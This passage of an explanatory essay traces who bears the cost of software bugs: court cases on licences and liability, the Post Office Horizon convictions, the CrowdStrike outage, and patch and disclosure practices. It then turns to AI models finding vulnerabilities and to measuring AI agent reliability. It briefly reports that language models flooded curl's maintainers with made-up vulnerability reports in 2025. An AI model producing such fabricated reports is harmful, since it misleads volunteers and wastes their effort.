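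Strigini recommends backup claims, which are weaker claims that would still hold if the main one failed. If separate evidence showed that even the bad models had no more than one accident in 10,000 flights, the total risk would fall to about one in 100,000. A regulator who trusted the main claim completely would have no reason to ask for this evidence.

Safe operation under close monitoring also reduces the doubt. An aircraft model that crashed once in 100 flights would have only about one chance in 23,000 of completing 1,000 flights without an accident, so a clean record soon rules out the worst cases. Ruling out a crash rate of one in 100,000 takes much longer. While the record builds up, the first passengers bear most of the risk that the original claim was wrong. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes similar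 methods for driverless cars, including ways to use a good record from before a software change as evidence about the new version, provided there are grounds for believing that the change was an improvement.

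## 1980 to 2026: how the law left most losses from bugs with the customer

Most software goes on sale without anything like an aviation regulator's approval, and customers discover many of its faults when something goes wrong. In the United States, the law has usually left the resulting financial losses with the customer. Judges applied older rules about sales, accidents and dangerous products to software, and those rules did not cover most losses from bugs. Congress never passed a law assigning these losses to customers.

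### Three kinds of claim

| Claim | What the claimant must show | Usual obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of warranty | The software did not do what the seller promised, or was unfit for its ordinary purpose | Licence terms that disclaim the warranty or cap the damages |
| Negligence | The maker failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the harm | The rule against recovering purely financial loss; no recognised standard of careful programming |
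| Product liability | A defective product injured someone or damaged other property, in many states even if the maker was careful | Doubt whether software is a product; purely financial loss |

Warranty law looks like the customer's most promising route to compensation. Nearly every state has adopted the sales rules of the Uniform Commercial Code, which require goods from a regular dealer to be fit for their ordinary purpose even if the dealer never promised this. But the code lets a seller disclaim that guarantee and exclude consequential damages, which are losses that follow from a failure, such as lost profits. A judge can refuse to enforce an exclusion that is unconscionable, or grossly unfair. The code presumes that it is unconscionable to exclude compensation for injuries from consumer goods, but makes no such presumption about commercial losses.

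Chatlos Systems, a manufacturer in New Jersey, bought a computer system from National Cash Register in 1974. For more than a year the seller failed to get most of the promised programs working. In 1980 a federal appeals court upheld the contract's exclusion of consequential damages. Chatlos could recover only the difference in value between the system it had ordered and the one it got, which came to about $202,000, though the price had been $46,020. Sellers could avoid paying that much by capping all damages at the price.

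Chatlos had also asked the trial judge to recognise "computer malpractice", modelled on claims against doctors. The judge refused, reasoning that an activity does not carry greater liability merely because it is complex and important to business. Doctors belong to a licensed profession with accepted methods, so they can testify about what a careful doctor would have done, but anyone may sell a program, and programmers disagree about methods.

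Even a customer who can prove carelessness may have no negligence claim. Suppose a fault in one program leads an engineer to design a beam that is too weak and a builder to bid too little for a job. A worker injured by the beam can sue the program's maker for negligence, but the builder has lost only money and must usually rely on the contract. *Washington Supreme Court Announces the Death of Contracts*, an article about construction disputes by the law firm Miller Nash, describes Washington's old rule that liability went no further than the contract "if nothing broke and no one bled". The usual justification is that businesses can bargain over financial losses in advance, and that one mistake can cause such losses for an almost unlimited number of people. Some courts have since relaxed the rule. The article criticizes a decision that let a property developer sue an engineering firm for negligence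 despite their contract.

Customers could not count on product liability law either, because it was unclear whether software was a product. In 1991 two people who had needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* lost their case against its publisher, because the appeals court did not regard the ideas in a book as a product. The judges suggested that software that failed to do its job might be one, but they did not have to decide. In contract cases, courts generally treated software as goods, so customers were subject to sales law, which let makers disclaim responsibility much more easily than product liability law did.

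### Licences inside the box

A disclaimer protects a seller only if it is part of the contract. Software makers often printed their licences on packaging inside the box, so customers first saw them after paying. These became known as shrinkwrap licences, after the plastic film around the package. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to enforce one against Step-Saver, a company that ordered its software by telephone. The judges treated the licence as a proposal to change a contract that Step-Saver and the seller had already made.

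The decision that did most to establish these licences concerned resold telephone listings rather than a bug. ProCD had combined more than 3,000 telephone directories into a database, which it sold to consumers for less than it charged businesses. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the consumer version and resold the listings online, which the licence forbade. In *ProCD, Incorporated, v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit held that shrinkwrap licences bind the buyer unless their terms are objectionable under ordinary contract law. According to the Berkman Klein Center's case summary, *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, the court considered this fair provided that the buyer has notice of the licence, a chance to read and reject it, and a refund on rejecting it.

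These protections help someone who reads the terms and dislikes them. They are much less useful against a bug, which the customer will probably discover only after accepting the licence.

### A bid that was $1.95 million too low

M.A. Mortenson, a national construction company, ordered eight copies of a bidding program from Timberline Software in July 1993. That December, while Mortenson was using it to prepare a bid for a hospital project in Seattle, the program displayed "Abort: Cannot find alternate" 19 times in one day. Mortenson submitted the bid anyway, won the contract, and then learned that the bid was about $1.95 million lower than intended. ENR's *Liability Disclaimers Lead Way As Digital Age Issues Weigh In* puts the bid at $70 million, so the error was a little under 3%.

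After Mortenson sued, a Timberline memorandum came to light from May 1993, seven weeks before Mortenson ordered the software. It described a bug that caused "two rather obscure problems" when four conditions coincided, and concluded that this did not appear to be a major problem. Other customers had encountered the bug, and Timberline had sent some of them a newer version. Timberline's lead programmer later acknowledged that the four conditions could reproduce Mortenson's error message.

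Timberline's licence limited damages to the licence fee. Johnson (2000), in *MA Mortenson Co. v. Timberline Software Corporation*, explained why the Washington Supreme Court enforced that limit. The purchase order was not the whole contract, because it left important matters open. The licence was on every packet of disks and inside the manuals, and Mortenson accepted it by using the program. Mortenson said its staff had never seen the terms, because Timberline's dealer had opened the packets and installed the software. The court assumed this was true but held that it made no difference.

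Mortenson also argued that the limit was unconscionable because Timberline had not disclosed the bug. Johnson answered that a judge must assess a term as it stood when the parties made the contract, and that a hidden defect that appears later does not make it unfair. He relied on an earlier case about boat engines, which described such terms as sharing out "unknown or undeterminable risks". This is the weakest part of the opinion, because the risk was unknown to Mortenson but not to Timberline, which had described it in writing before the sale.

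Sanders, dissenting, thought the parties had made their contract when the dealer signed Mortenson's purchase order. On that view the licence was a later proposal, as in Step-Saver's case, and a trial court should decide whether Mortenson had agreed to it. He accused the majority of "blind deference" to how software makers preferred to do business.

The case shows how acceptance of buggy software could reinforce itself. Once customers had put up with such licence terms for long enough, a court could presume that customers accepted them. The court counted the "unquestioned use" of such licences throughout the industry as evidence that Mortenson had agreed to one. The trial judge had remarked that the ruling might have been different in 1985.

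Timberline's memorandum also resembles Adams's advice, based on IBM's data, to leave a rare fault alone until it affects someone. That may be sensible when a failure means restarting a machine. But under the licence, Timberline could decide whether to leave the fault alone while Mortenson bore nearly all of the risk.

### Two attempts at a law for software

In 1999 the body that drafts model laws for American states approved the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA), which would have given shrinkwrap licences a firm basis in legislation nationwide. Consumer groups, libraries and many state attorneys general opposed it, partly because its original version allowed vendors to disable a customer's software remotely during a dispute. Only Virginia and Maryland adopted it, and several other states passed laws to shield their residents from it. Its sponsors stopped promoting it in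 2003. The defeat did not help customers much, because judges were already enforcing such licences.

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and lawyers, had withdrawn from UCITA before its approval. In 2009 it issued principles for software contracts. Under one of them, a company that sells software guarantees that the software has no serious hidden defects that the company knows about, and no disclaimer can remove this guarantee. Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, often opponents, jointly asked the institute to delay the principles. The principles are only recommendations to courts, but the one on hidden defects would have let Mortenson use Timberline's memorandum to argue against the cap.

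### When somebody is hurt

Claimants have a much better chance when software causes a physical injury. In September 2007 Jean Bookout was leaving a highway in Oklahoma in a 2005 Toyota Camry when the car sped up. She pulled the parking brake and left long skid marks, but the car hit an embankment. Bookout was badly injured, and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. Toyota said Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal.

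Michael Barr, a software expert, testified for the claimants in *Bookout v. Toyota* after he and his colleagues had spent more than a year studying Toyota's source code in a guarded room. One of the many tasks running on the engine's computer helped control the throttle. Barr said that a change to a single bit of memory could stop that task and leave the throttle open, and that the backup protections would not reliably catch the failure. He could show that such a failure was possible, but nobody could prove from any record that it had happened in Bookout's car. NASA engineers who examined Toyota's system for the US government had reported in 2011 that they found no electronic cause for such accidents, though they could not rule one out.

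In October 2013 the jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million, half to Bookout and half to Schwarz's family. It also found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard, and Toyota settled before the jury could set punitive damages.

None of the usual obstacles applied. The harm was physical, so the financial-loss rule was irrelevant. A car is plainly a product, so nobody had to decide whether software alone would count as one. The car industry also had written rules for safe programming, so the experts could compare Toyota's code with them, though few claimants could afford such an investigation. The verdict is good evidence that a jury can hold a maker responsible for software even when nobody can reproduce the failure. It is weaker evidence about the law, since a jury's verdict sets no precedent and the settlement prevented an appeal.

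### The Post Office and the presumption that computers work

A rule of evidence can also put the cost of a bug on the wrong person. From 1999 the British Post Office installed an accounting system called Horizon, made by Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most of the branches. If Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster responsible, demanded the missing money and often prosecuted.

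Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended dropping this requirement because it thought the rule was burdensome and believed that most computer errors were either immediately obvious or caused by wrong data. After Parliament repealed the requirement, courts went back to presuming that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not. A defendant could in principle provide such evidence, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the technical records that might have contained it.

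The Law Commission was wrong about systems like Horizon. In 2015 a sub-postmaster recorded a transfer of £8,000 in cash to a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland. The screen did not clear, so she pressed the key again. Horizon recorded the transfer four times and showed £24,000 missing. Nothing crashed, and the data she typed were correct.

A good general record would not have justified the presumption either. Suppose a system serves 12,000 branches and shows a false shortfall in one of every 10,000 weekly accounts. It is right 99.99% of the time but still produces about 62 false shortfalls a year. If sub-postmasters also commit 62 thefts a year, half of the shortfalls are false, but a court that considers only the 99.99% accuracy rate will be almost certain that each defendant is guilty.

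Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software. In 2010 a judge sentenced Seema Misra, who was pregnant, to 15 months in prison on a charge of stealing about £74,000. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, and Parliament cancelled most of the others by statute in May 2024. The Ministry of Justice began consulting on the legal presumption that computers work correctly only in January 2025.

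### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers an update for Falcon, a program that monitors Windows computers for attacks. The update required Falcon to examine 21 pieces of information, but another part of the program supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing one, it accessed memory it was not allowed to read, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers could not restart normally, so staff had to repair them by hand.

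The CrowdStrike update crashed more than eight million computers, Stempel reported for Reuters. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled 7,000 flights, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). In October 2024, Delta sued CrowdStrike in Georgia over losses it put at about $500 million.

Delta's June 2022 contract with CrowdStrike capped CrowdStrike's liability. It also excluded indirect and consequential damages "of any kind", as CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* explains. Delta therefore needed a claim that the contract did not control. One was gross negligence (a failure to take even slight care), which Georgia courts do not let a contract excuse. Delta alleged that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer.

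In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe rejected some of Delta's claims against CrowdStrike and let others proceed, including gross negligence. Reuters treated the ruling as a success for Delta, while Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* emphasised the claims Delta had lost. Ellerbe applied the financial-loss rule, noting that two "sophisticated business entities" could have agreed to avoid it. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Delta allowed to proceed with lawsuit against CrowdStrike over outage* reports that the gross negligence claim survived because Delta alleged a "confidential relationship" between the companies, which courts rarely recognise in ordinary business dealings. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish that CrowdStrike was careless.

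CrowdStrike expects the contract to limit anything it owes to less than $10 million, under 2% of what Delta says it lost. It also blames Delta's own systems for the slow recovery, since other airlines were flying normally sooner. In its accounts for the quarter to 30 April 2026, CrowdStrike reported that the two sides were still collecting evidence. The US government has since ended its investigation into Delta's disruption, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*.

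Stranded passengers had no contract with CrowdStrike, so no licence terms blocked their claims. They sued for negligence and public nuisance, seeking the cost of new flights, hotels and missed work. A federal judge dismissed the case in June 2025 because the Airline Deregulation Act, which stops states from regulating airline prices and services, overrode their claims (Bloomberg Tax, *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage*, 2025). The Fifth Circuit (2026) upheld the dismissal in May without giving reasons. The passengers then asked the full court to rehear the case (Chiem, *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit*, 2026).

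Customers' insurers have covered some of the losses. United Airlines is suing Homesite for $5 million and says every other insurer in its group paid its share, as Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026) reports. Homesite replies that others have already compensated United in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*. Insurance spreads a loss among many customers but does not by itself move it to the software's maker. An insurer that sues in its customer's place generally has no better rights than the customer, so the same cap applies.

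CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies* lists expenses from the outage, after insurance, of $60.1 million in the year to January 2025 and $117.7 million in the following year. The next quarter added $18.1 million. These sums include lawyers' fees, so they do not show how much customers received. They do suggest that a software maker has reasons to avoid a disaster on this scale even when contracts limit its liability.

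### How buggy is too buggy?

Defenders of the American rules point out that nobody can remove every bug from a large program. If makers were liable for every bug, hardly anyone could afford to sell software. Makers also do not know what each copy is for. A contractor could use Timberline's program to price a garage or a hospital, and only the contractor knew how much depended on the answer. The contractor could check the total or buy insurance. If Timberline had to cover such losses, it would charge every customer more, and small builders would help to pay for the risks of large ones. In *ProCD*, Judge Easterbrook warned that making sellers pay for every shortfall in performance would "drive prices through the ceiling". New companies, and volunteers who give programs away, might stop making software altogether.

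In *On Software Liabilities*, the security expert Schneier accepts that software is complicated but denies that this should exempt its makers from liability. No restaurant can remove every risk of food poisoning, yet courts hold restaurants responsible for some cases. Courts also divide the blame for car accidents among drivers, manufacturers and others. Schneier's complaint, which he first made in 2003, is that the owner of an attacked network bears the entire cost, though he does not want software makers to pay for all of it either.

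The argument about varied uses is a good reason to limit liability for bugs that nobody knew about, but a poor one when the maker knows of a bug and could warn customers cheaply. Suppose a company could send a corrected version to 5,000 customers for $10 each, or $50,000. If it doesn't, there is a 10% chance that one customer will lose $1.95 million, so the expected loss is $195,000, far more than the cost of sending the correction. But if the licence limits damages to a fee of $5,000, the company's expected liability is only $500, and it saves money by staying silent unless it fears for its reputation. Under an ordinary negligence rule, it would have to pay the full loss, because a reasonable company would have sent the correction.

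Most bugs are harder to judge. Jim Dempsey, whose proposal Schneier's essay discusses, concluded that warranty, negligence, product liability and certification would all require an answer to the same question, "How buggy is too buggy?" Dempsey divides security flaws into those that a maker should easily have found, those that no maker could reasonably be expected to find, and those in between. For the easy ones, he would set a minimum standard based on published lists of common weaknesses, much as a building code forbids known dangers, and hold makers liable for falling below it. For harder flaws, a maker that had followed good development practices could claim a safe harbour from liability.

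Robert Thau, a reader of Schneier's essay, pointed out that understanding a type of flaw does not mean that anyone can find every instance of it. Another reader feared that a safe harbour would excuse makers who followed every procedure and still produced something dangerous. Aviation standards have a similar weakness, since following a process does not show how often a program will fail. This matters less in a negligence case, because the court asks whether the maker took reasonable care, and the maker's process is direct evidence of that. A safe harbour would still leave some injured customers without compensation.

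In March 2023 the Biden administration took much the same approach in its National Cybersecurity Strategy. It asked Congress for a law that would stop software makers with market power from disclaiming all liability by contract and set higher standards of care for software in high-risk uses. The law would also include a safe harbour for makers that developed their software securely. Congress had not passed such a law when the administration left office in January 2025. Meanwhile, the European Union has decided to treat software as a product in liability law.

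In a 2026 opinion piece for ISACA, an association for people who audit and secure computer systems, one writer asked whether American software makers were at last becoming responsible for the damage they cause, or whether that was "wishful thinking". The same writer had told *The New York Times* in 1999 that software vendors should be liable for defects, just as carmakers must recall faulty cars and repair them for free.

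## From 1995: release first, repair later

Software makers, unlike carmakers, could send repairs to their customers, but until the mid-1990s this usually meant posting disks. Suppose 500,000 customers are waiting for a program with 50 known bugs. Fixing the bugs first would take a month and cost the company $1 million in lost sales. Releasing the program now and posting corrected disks later, at $2 each, would also cost $1 million. If customers can download the correction instead, sending it costs almost nothing, so early release is cheaper. Customers' losses from the bugs in the meantime have little effect on the company's decision, because the licence makes customers bear them.

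Online updates let a company treat a known bug as work to finish after release. Windows 98 included a service for downloading fixes, and later versions of Windows could install them automatically.

### Why it paid to be early

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Anderson blamed insecure software at least as much on makers' incentives as on technical difficulties. A word processor becomes more useful to each customer as more people use it, because they can exchange files. Most of its cost goes into the first copy, and customers who have stored years of work in it find it expensive to switch. These conditions tend to give most of the market to one company, often one that started early, so a company that spent a month removing rare bugs could lose far more than a month's sales. Anderson therefore thought it rational in many such markets to "ship it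 on Tuesday and get it right by version 3".

Customers might have paid more for better programs if they could have recognised them. Anderson borrowed an example from the economist George Akerlof, in which 100 good used cars are worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones $1,000. Buyers who cannot tell them apart offer the average, $2,000. Nobody sells a good car at that price, so only bad cars remain and the price falls to $1,000. The example fits security flaws better than ordinary bugs, because customers learn about ordinary bugs from experience and from each other, but may see no sign of a security flaw until somebody attacks.

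### "Good enough" software

Some people in the industry defended early release as good practice. Edward Yourdon, a consultant known for books on programming methods, argued in 1995 that "good enough" software was often what customers needed. *Good Enough Quality* (Bach, 1997) required that the product have sufficient benefits and no critical problems, that the benefits sufficiently outweigh the problems, and that further improvement do more harm than good. Improvement can do harm by making customers wait. A critic writing for InformIT, a site for programmers, replied that teams should ridicule such "pseudo-economic arguments" and stop treating bugs as inevitable.

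Bach's conditions are sensible, but whether a product meets them depends on who decides what is critical. Timberline decided that its bidding program had only "obscure" problems, and Mortenson bore the loss. Managers under pressure can also lower the standard as a release date approaches. A tester's column, Microsoft's *Good Enough*, advised teams to agree at the start which bugs they must fix before release and which can wait. On the tester's own team, programmers could not write new code while they had a high-priority bug to fix.

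Companies also let outsiders try unfinished versions, a practice called beta testing. The web made this cheap, and Netscape let anyone download test versions of its browser. Beta testers use a program much as later customers do, so they are good at finding the faults that would cause the most frequent failures.

### The repair cycle

Repairing software after release takes five steps. A user reports a failure. A programmer reproduces it, finds the fault, and writes a correction, called a patch. The company then distributes the patch. For the program that divides by (n − 100), every step is easy, because the crash happens whenever n is 100 and comes from a single line.

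The cycle works much less well when a failure is hard to reproduce. The Therac-25 in Tyler gave a second patient a fatal overdose before anyone could reproduce the first. A patch for a rare failure is also hard to check. If a program fails on one run in 50, a patch that does nothing will still be followed by ten clean runs 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). The programmer would need 149 clean runs to be 95% confident that the failure rate had fallen.

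To fix a bug, a programmer needs a faulty line of code to correct, but a language model's false answers seldom come from a faulty line. One patch can fix every copy of a program only because the copies are alike, which is also why one bad update from CrowdStrike could crash millions of computers.

### Why attackers make rare faults matter

Adams advised customers to leave a rare fault alone until it affected them. This is reasonable if failures happen by chance, but a fault that ordinary users would meet once in 5,000 years can cause a failure every day if someone triggers it on purpose. A vulnerability is a fault that lets an attacker do something the system's owner has not allowed. How often ordinary users meet it doesn't reliably show how dangerous it is, because attackers look for things to try that ordinary users never do.

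Anderson calculated how hard it is to find such faults before an attacker does. Suppose a program has a million bugs, and each takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one bug. A defender who tests for ten million hours will find about 10,000, or 1% of the total, so the chance that the attacker's bug is among them is about 1%. (Anderson's paper gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, an arithmetic error that weakens his point.) If only one bug in 100 is useful for an attack, the attacker needs about 100 helpers, but their combined effort is still far less than the defender's. Anderson thought a better compiler might improve the defender's odds by removing a whole class of bugs at once, or engineers could make the security-critical part of the system small enough to find all its bugs.

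Attacks had already become a serious problem for Microsoft. In July 2001 a program called Code Red spread by itself through a flaw in Microsoft's web server and infected more than 350,000 computers in a day. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but many owners had not installed it. In January 2002 Bill Gates, the company's chairman, wrote to employees that when they had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, they should fix the problems. Microsoft then stopped most new work on Windows for several weeks while programmers took security training and searched the existing code for flaws.

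A reader commenting on a blog post by the computer scientist Regehr recalled that Gates had also asked for static analysis tools, which search code for common mistakes without running it. Regehr, revisiting Hoare's 1996 paper sixteen years later, was unsure that such tools had made much difference, since Microsoft and everyone else still issued so many patches. But the number of patches is an ambiguous measure, because a company that looks harder for faults will find more. Regehr thought software makers were still "stuck with a deploy-and-patch model", and that only formal verification offered a better way out.

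### Numbers, deadlines and rewards

To repair a vulnerability, people first have to agree which one they are discussing. In 1999 MITRE, a non-profit that works for the US government, launched a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives each flaw a number. CVE-2026-5194, for example, is a flaw in wolfSSL, a library that programs use for secure connections. It would have let an attacker forge the certificate that identifies a bank's website. A hospital can use the number to check whether its equipment has the flaw and whether a patch exists.

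Someone who discovers a vulnerability has to decide when to publish it. Immediate publication helps attackers, but if the discoverer stays silent, the maker can put off the repair indefinitely. The usual compromise is to tell the maker privately and publish after a fixed delay. Project Zero, a team at Google that looks for vulnerabilities, settled on 90 days and defended the deadline as a clear incentive for makers to improve (Google Project Zero, 2019). From 2021 the team allowed up to 30 more days for users to install a patch. It later began naming the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw (Willis, 2025).

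Software makers also pay people to report flaws. Netscape offered these rewards, called bug bounties, in October 1995 for bugs in a test version of its browser. Until 2026, finding bugs took so much skilled time that few people would do it for nothing, so it made sense to offer bounties.

### What models found in 2026

In February, Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported that a model from Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, had found more than 500 serious, previously unknown flaws in open-source libraries. By April a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Anthropic (2026). Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to it, and Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May they had together found more than 10,000 high- or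 critical-severity flaws in important software.

Repair was much slower, at least in open-source software. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the company's public counts in May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November:

| Anthropic's reports to open-source projects | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
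| Vulnerabilities reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The projects' maintainers patched about three of the flaws a day between the two dates. At that rate, clearing the November backlog alone would take more than three and a half years. The estimate is rough because Anthropic misses some patches and, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026), has since removed duplicates from its totals. The backlog also leaves out most of what the models found. By November they had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had examined 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those as real.

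Organisations that searched their own code did better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox, and companies using another Claude model patched more than 2,100 in three weeks. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to staffing, since open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

The free program curl transfers data over the internet and runs on more than 30 billion devices, according to the security company AISLE (2026). In 2025 its maintainers had to sort through many reports that language models had made up. The Russian news item *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026) says the share of reports they could confirm fell from over 15% to under 5%. They ended their bug bounty on 1 February 2026.

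The quality of reports then improved sharply. In October, curl's lead developer wrote in *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026) that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring, and that AI had helped with every one of the hundreds received in recent months. Many included working demonstrations of the failure, which researchers had once found very difficult to produce. AI had therefore made faults much easier to report and reproduce, but someone still had to decide whether each one was dangerous, which takes hours or days according to Stenberg's slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026).

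The curl maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July. In October they received about ten a day for a time, Stenberg wrote in a newsletter, *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg announced that they would handle all but the most serious reports in public so that more people could help. This gives attackers more time to exploit the minor flaws, which Stenberg regretted but saw no way to avoid.

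In November an automatic scan by Anthropic reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) says the maintainers classed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and following the advice in the remaining report would have created the flaw it described. Two weeks later, 11 of the bugs still needed fixing. These results are consistent with the 94% that security firms confirmed, because nobody had reviewed the curl findings before sending them, and curl's maintainers had recently raised their standard for calling a bug a vulnerability. Curl is one of the most carefully examined programs in the world, so other projects may contain worse flaws.

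Stenberg noticed that AI tends to find bugs that no user has encountered. They resemble Hoare's gentle mosquitoes. Some depend on combinations of options that real applications are unlikely to use, and Stenberg saw no benefit to users in treating those as security problems. This seems right as long as an attacker cannot trigger the combination. Adams's advice still holds for harmless bugs, but someone must first establish that they are harmless, which takes most of the effort when there are thousands of reports.

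### Shorter deadlines

Anderson's calculation assumed that different testers find different bugs. Anthropic now sees more cases of separate searches finding the same bug. This should help defenders, since a bug they patch is more likely to be one an attacker would have found, but only if they patch it first.

Anthropic and Project Zero have responded by giving makers less time before disclosing flaws. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the delay from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for others, starting 1 January 2027. Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero will move to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. The team now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year.

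Silvanovich also ended the extra 30 days for installing patches. A patch shows what was wrong, and attackers with language models can use that information to build an attack almost at once. Anthropic will still generally wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. Silvanovich's argument seems stronger for open-source programs, because anyone can compare their old and new code, though a delay may still hinder less capable attackers.

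They also disagree about severity. Silvanovich applies one deadline to every flaw, because a flaw's severity affects how much damage it can do but not how likely an attacker is to find it. That is true, but a maker with more reports than its programmers can handle still has to fix the most damaging flaws first. Makers warned Project Zero that an immediate move to very short deadlines could lead them to fix the flaws it reported ahead of worse ones, or to stop trying to meet the deadlines. This is partly why the reductions are gradual.

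### More code and less use of each line

Language models also write code, which may make it harder to find ordinary bugs in the usual way, through use. The blogger fffej expects AI to make the amount of code grow faster than people's use of software. Each piece of code would then get less use, and its bugs would take longer to appear.

Suppose people use a function 1,000 times a day, and a fault makes it fail once in 100,000 uses. The fault will appear after 100 days on average. If the code quadruples but total use stays the same, the function gets 250 uses a day and the average wait is 400 days. After 100 days, users will have met about 63% of such faults in the first case but 22% in the second. Someone who counted bug reports per line would think the larger codebase was almost three times as good, even though it had as many faults per line.

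Insurers have a similar problem with accidents that nobody has reported yet. They estimate the cost from past claims, but fffej points out that the past record for software comes from a time when people wrote much less code. fffej gives no measurements and is less confident about how much use will grow than about the growth in code. Automated searches could also find some faults before users do, but curl's maintainers have learned that such searches are not yet good at picking out the faults that matter.

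### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union has made parts of the repair cycle a legal duty. Its Cyber Resilience Act covers products "with digital elements", from computer programs to baby monitors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to tell national cybersecurity teams and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, about any vulnerability in their products that attackers are exploiting. Under the timetable in ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), they must send a warning within 24 hours of learning of the attacks, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report no later than 14 days after a patch or other remedy becomes available.

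*CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026) quotes a definition under which manufacturers must report a vulnerability only when there is "reliable evidence" that someone has abused it. This rule does not require them to report a flaw they know about if they have no such evidence.

From 11 December 2027, when the main duties begin, manufacturers may not put a product on the market with known exploitable vulnerabilities. They must repair without delay any they discover later, and generally provide security updates free of charge, for at least five years unless people are likely to use the product for less time. If they find a flaw in a component such as curl, they must tell whoever maintains it and share any fix they have written. This could relieve some of the volunteers, who mostly have no legal duty to repair what they give away, but it could also bring them even more reports.

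The Act would have done little for Mortenson. Timberline's program produced a wrong total without being attacked, so its bug was not a security flaw. Even after December 2027, a company may knowingly release a program with such bugs, and the Act will not require it to fix them.

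## 2023 to 2026: how agents fail in tests and in use

Repair after release works only if someone notices a failure and a programmer can reproduce it. Most of the usual tests of agents run each task once and report the share completed, which reveals little about how noticeable or reproducible an agent's failures are. That share has risen quickly, but unreliability was still the most common concern about AI when Anthropic questioned more than 80,000 people around the world. This concern included false statements and the work of checking for them.

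### What an average success rate hides

Suppose a shop tries two agents on ten kinds of customer request. The first handles nine kinds correctly every time and always fails on the tenth. The second succeeds on 90% of its attempts at every kind. Both average a 90% success rate, but the shop can use the first safely by sending the tenth kind of request to an employee. It can't do this with the second, because any request may go wrong.

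If the second agent's attempts are independent, its chance of handling eight requests in a row correctly is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. Some tests instead count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. With eight attempts, the same agent would fail only about one task in 100 million.

Rabanser and colleagues, a group at Princeton University, distinguish such agents by their outcome consistency, which is how far an agent either always succeeds or always fails when it repeats the same task. They run each task several times and call the share of successful runs p:

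    outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task run five times scores 1 if the agent succeeds every time, 0.36 if it succeeds four times and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. The task also scores 1 if the agent fails every time, because users can learn to avoid a task that always fails. Over many runs, the shop's first agent would score 1 and the second 0.64.

Running each task only five times can make an erratic agent look better than it is. An agent that succeeded at random half the time should score 0, but on some tasks it would by luck succeed, or fail, in four or all five runs, which raises its expected score to 0.2.

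### Twelve measures and 15 models

Outcome consistency is one of twelve measures, which Rabanser and colleagues group into four dimensions:

| Dimension | Measures | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes; kinds of action; order of actions; time and cost | Ran each task five times |
| Robustness | Tool faults; changed data formats; reworded instructions | Compared success with and without the disturbance |
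| Predictability | Calibration; discrimination; a combined score | Asked the agent after each task how confident it was, from 0 to 100 |
| Safety | Compliance with rules; severity of violations | Had another language model examine the record of each run |

An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination is whether it reports higher confidence for its successes than for its failures. An agent that reports 70% for every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but users can't tell from its confidence which tasks it failed.

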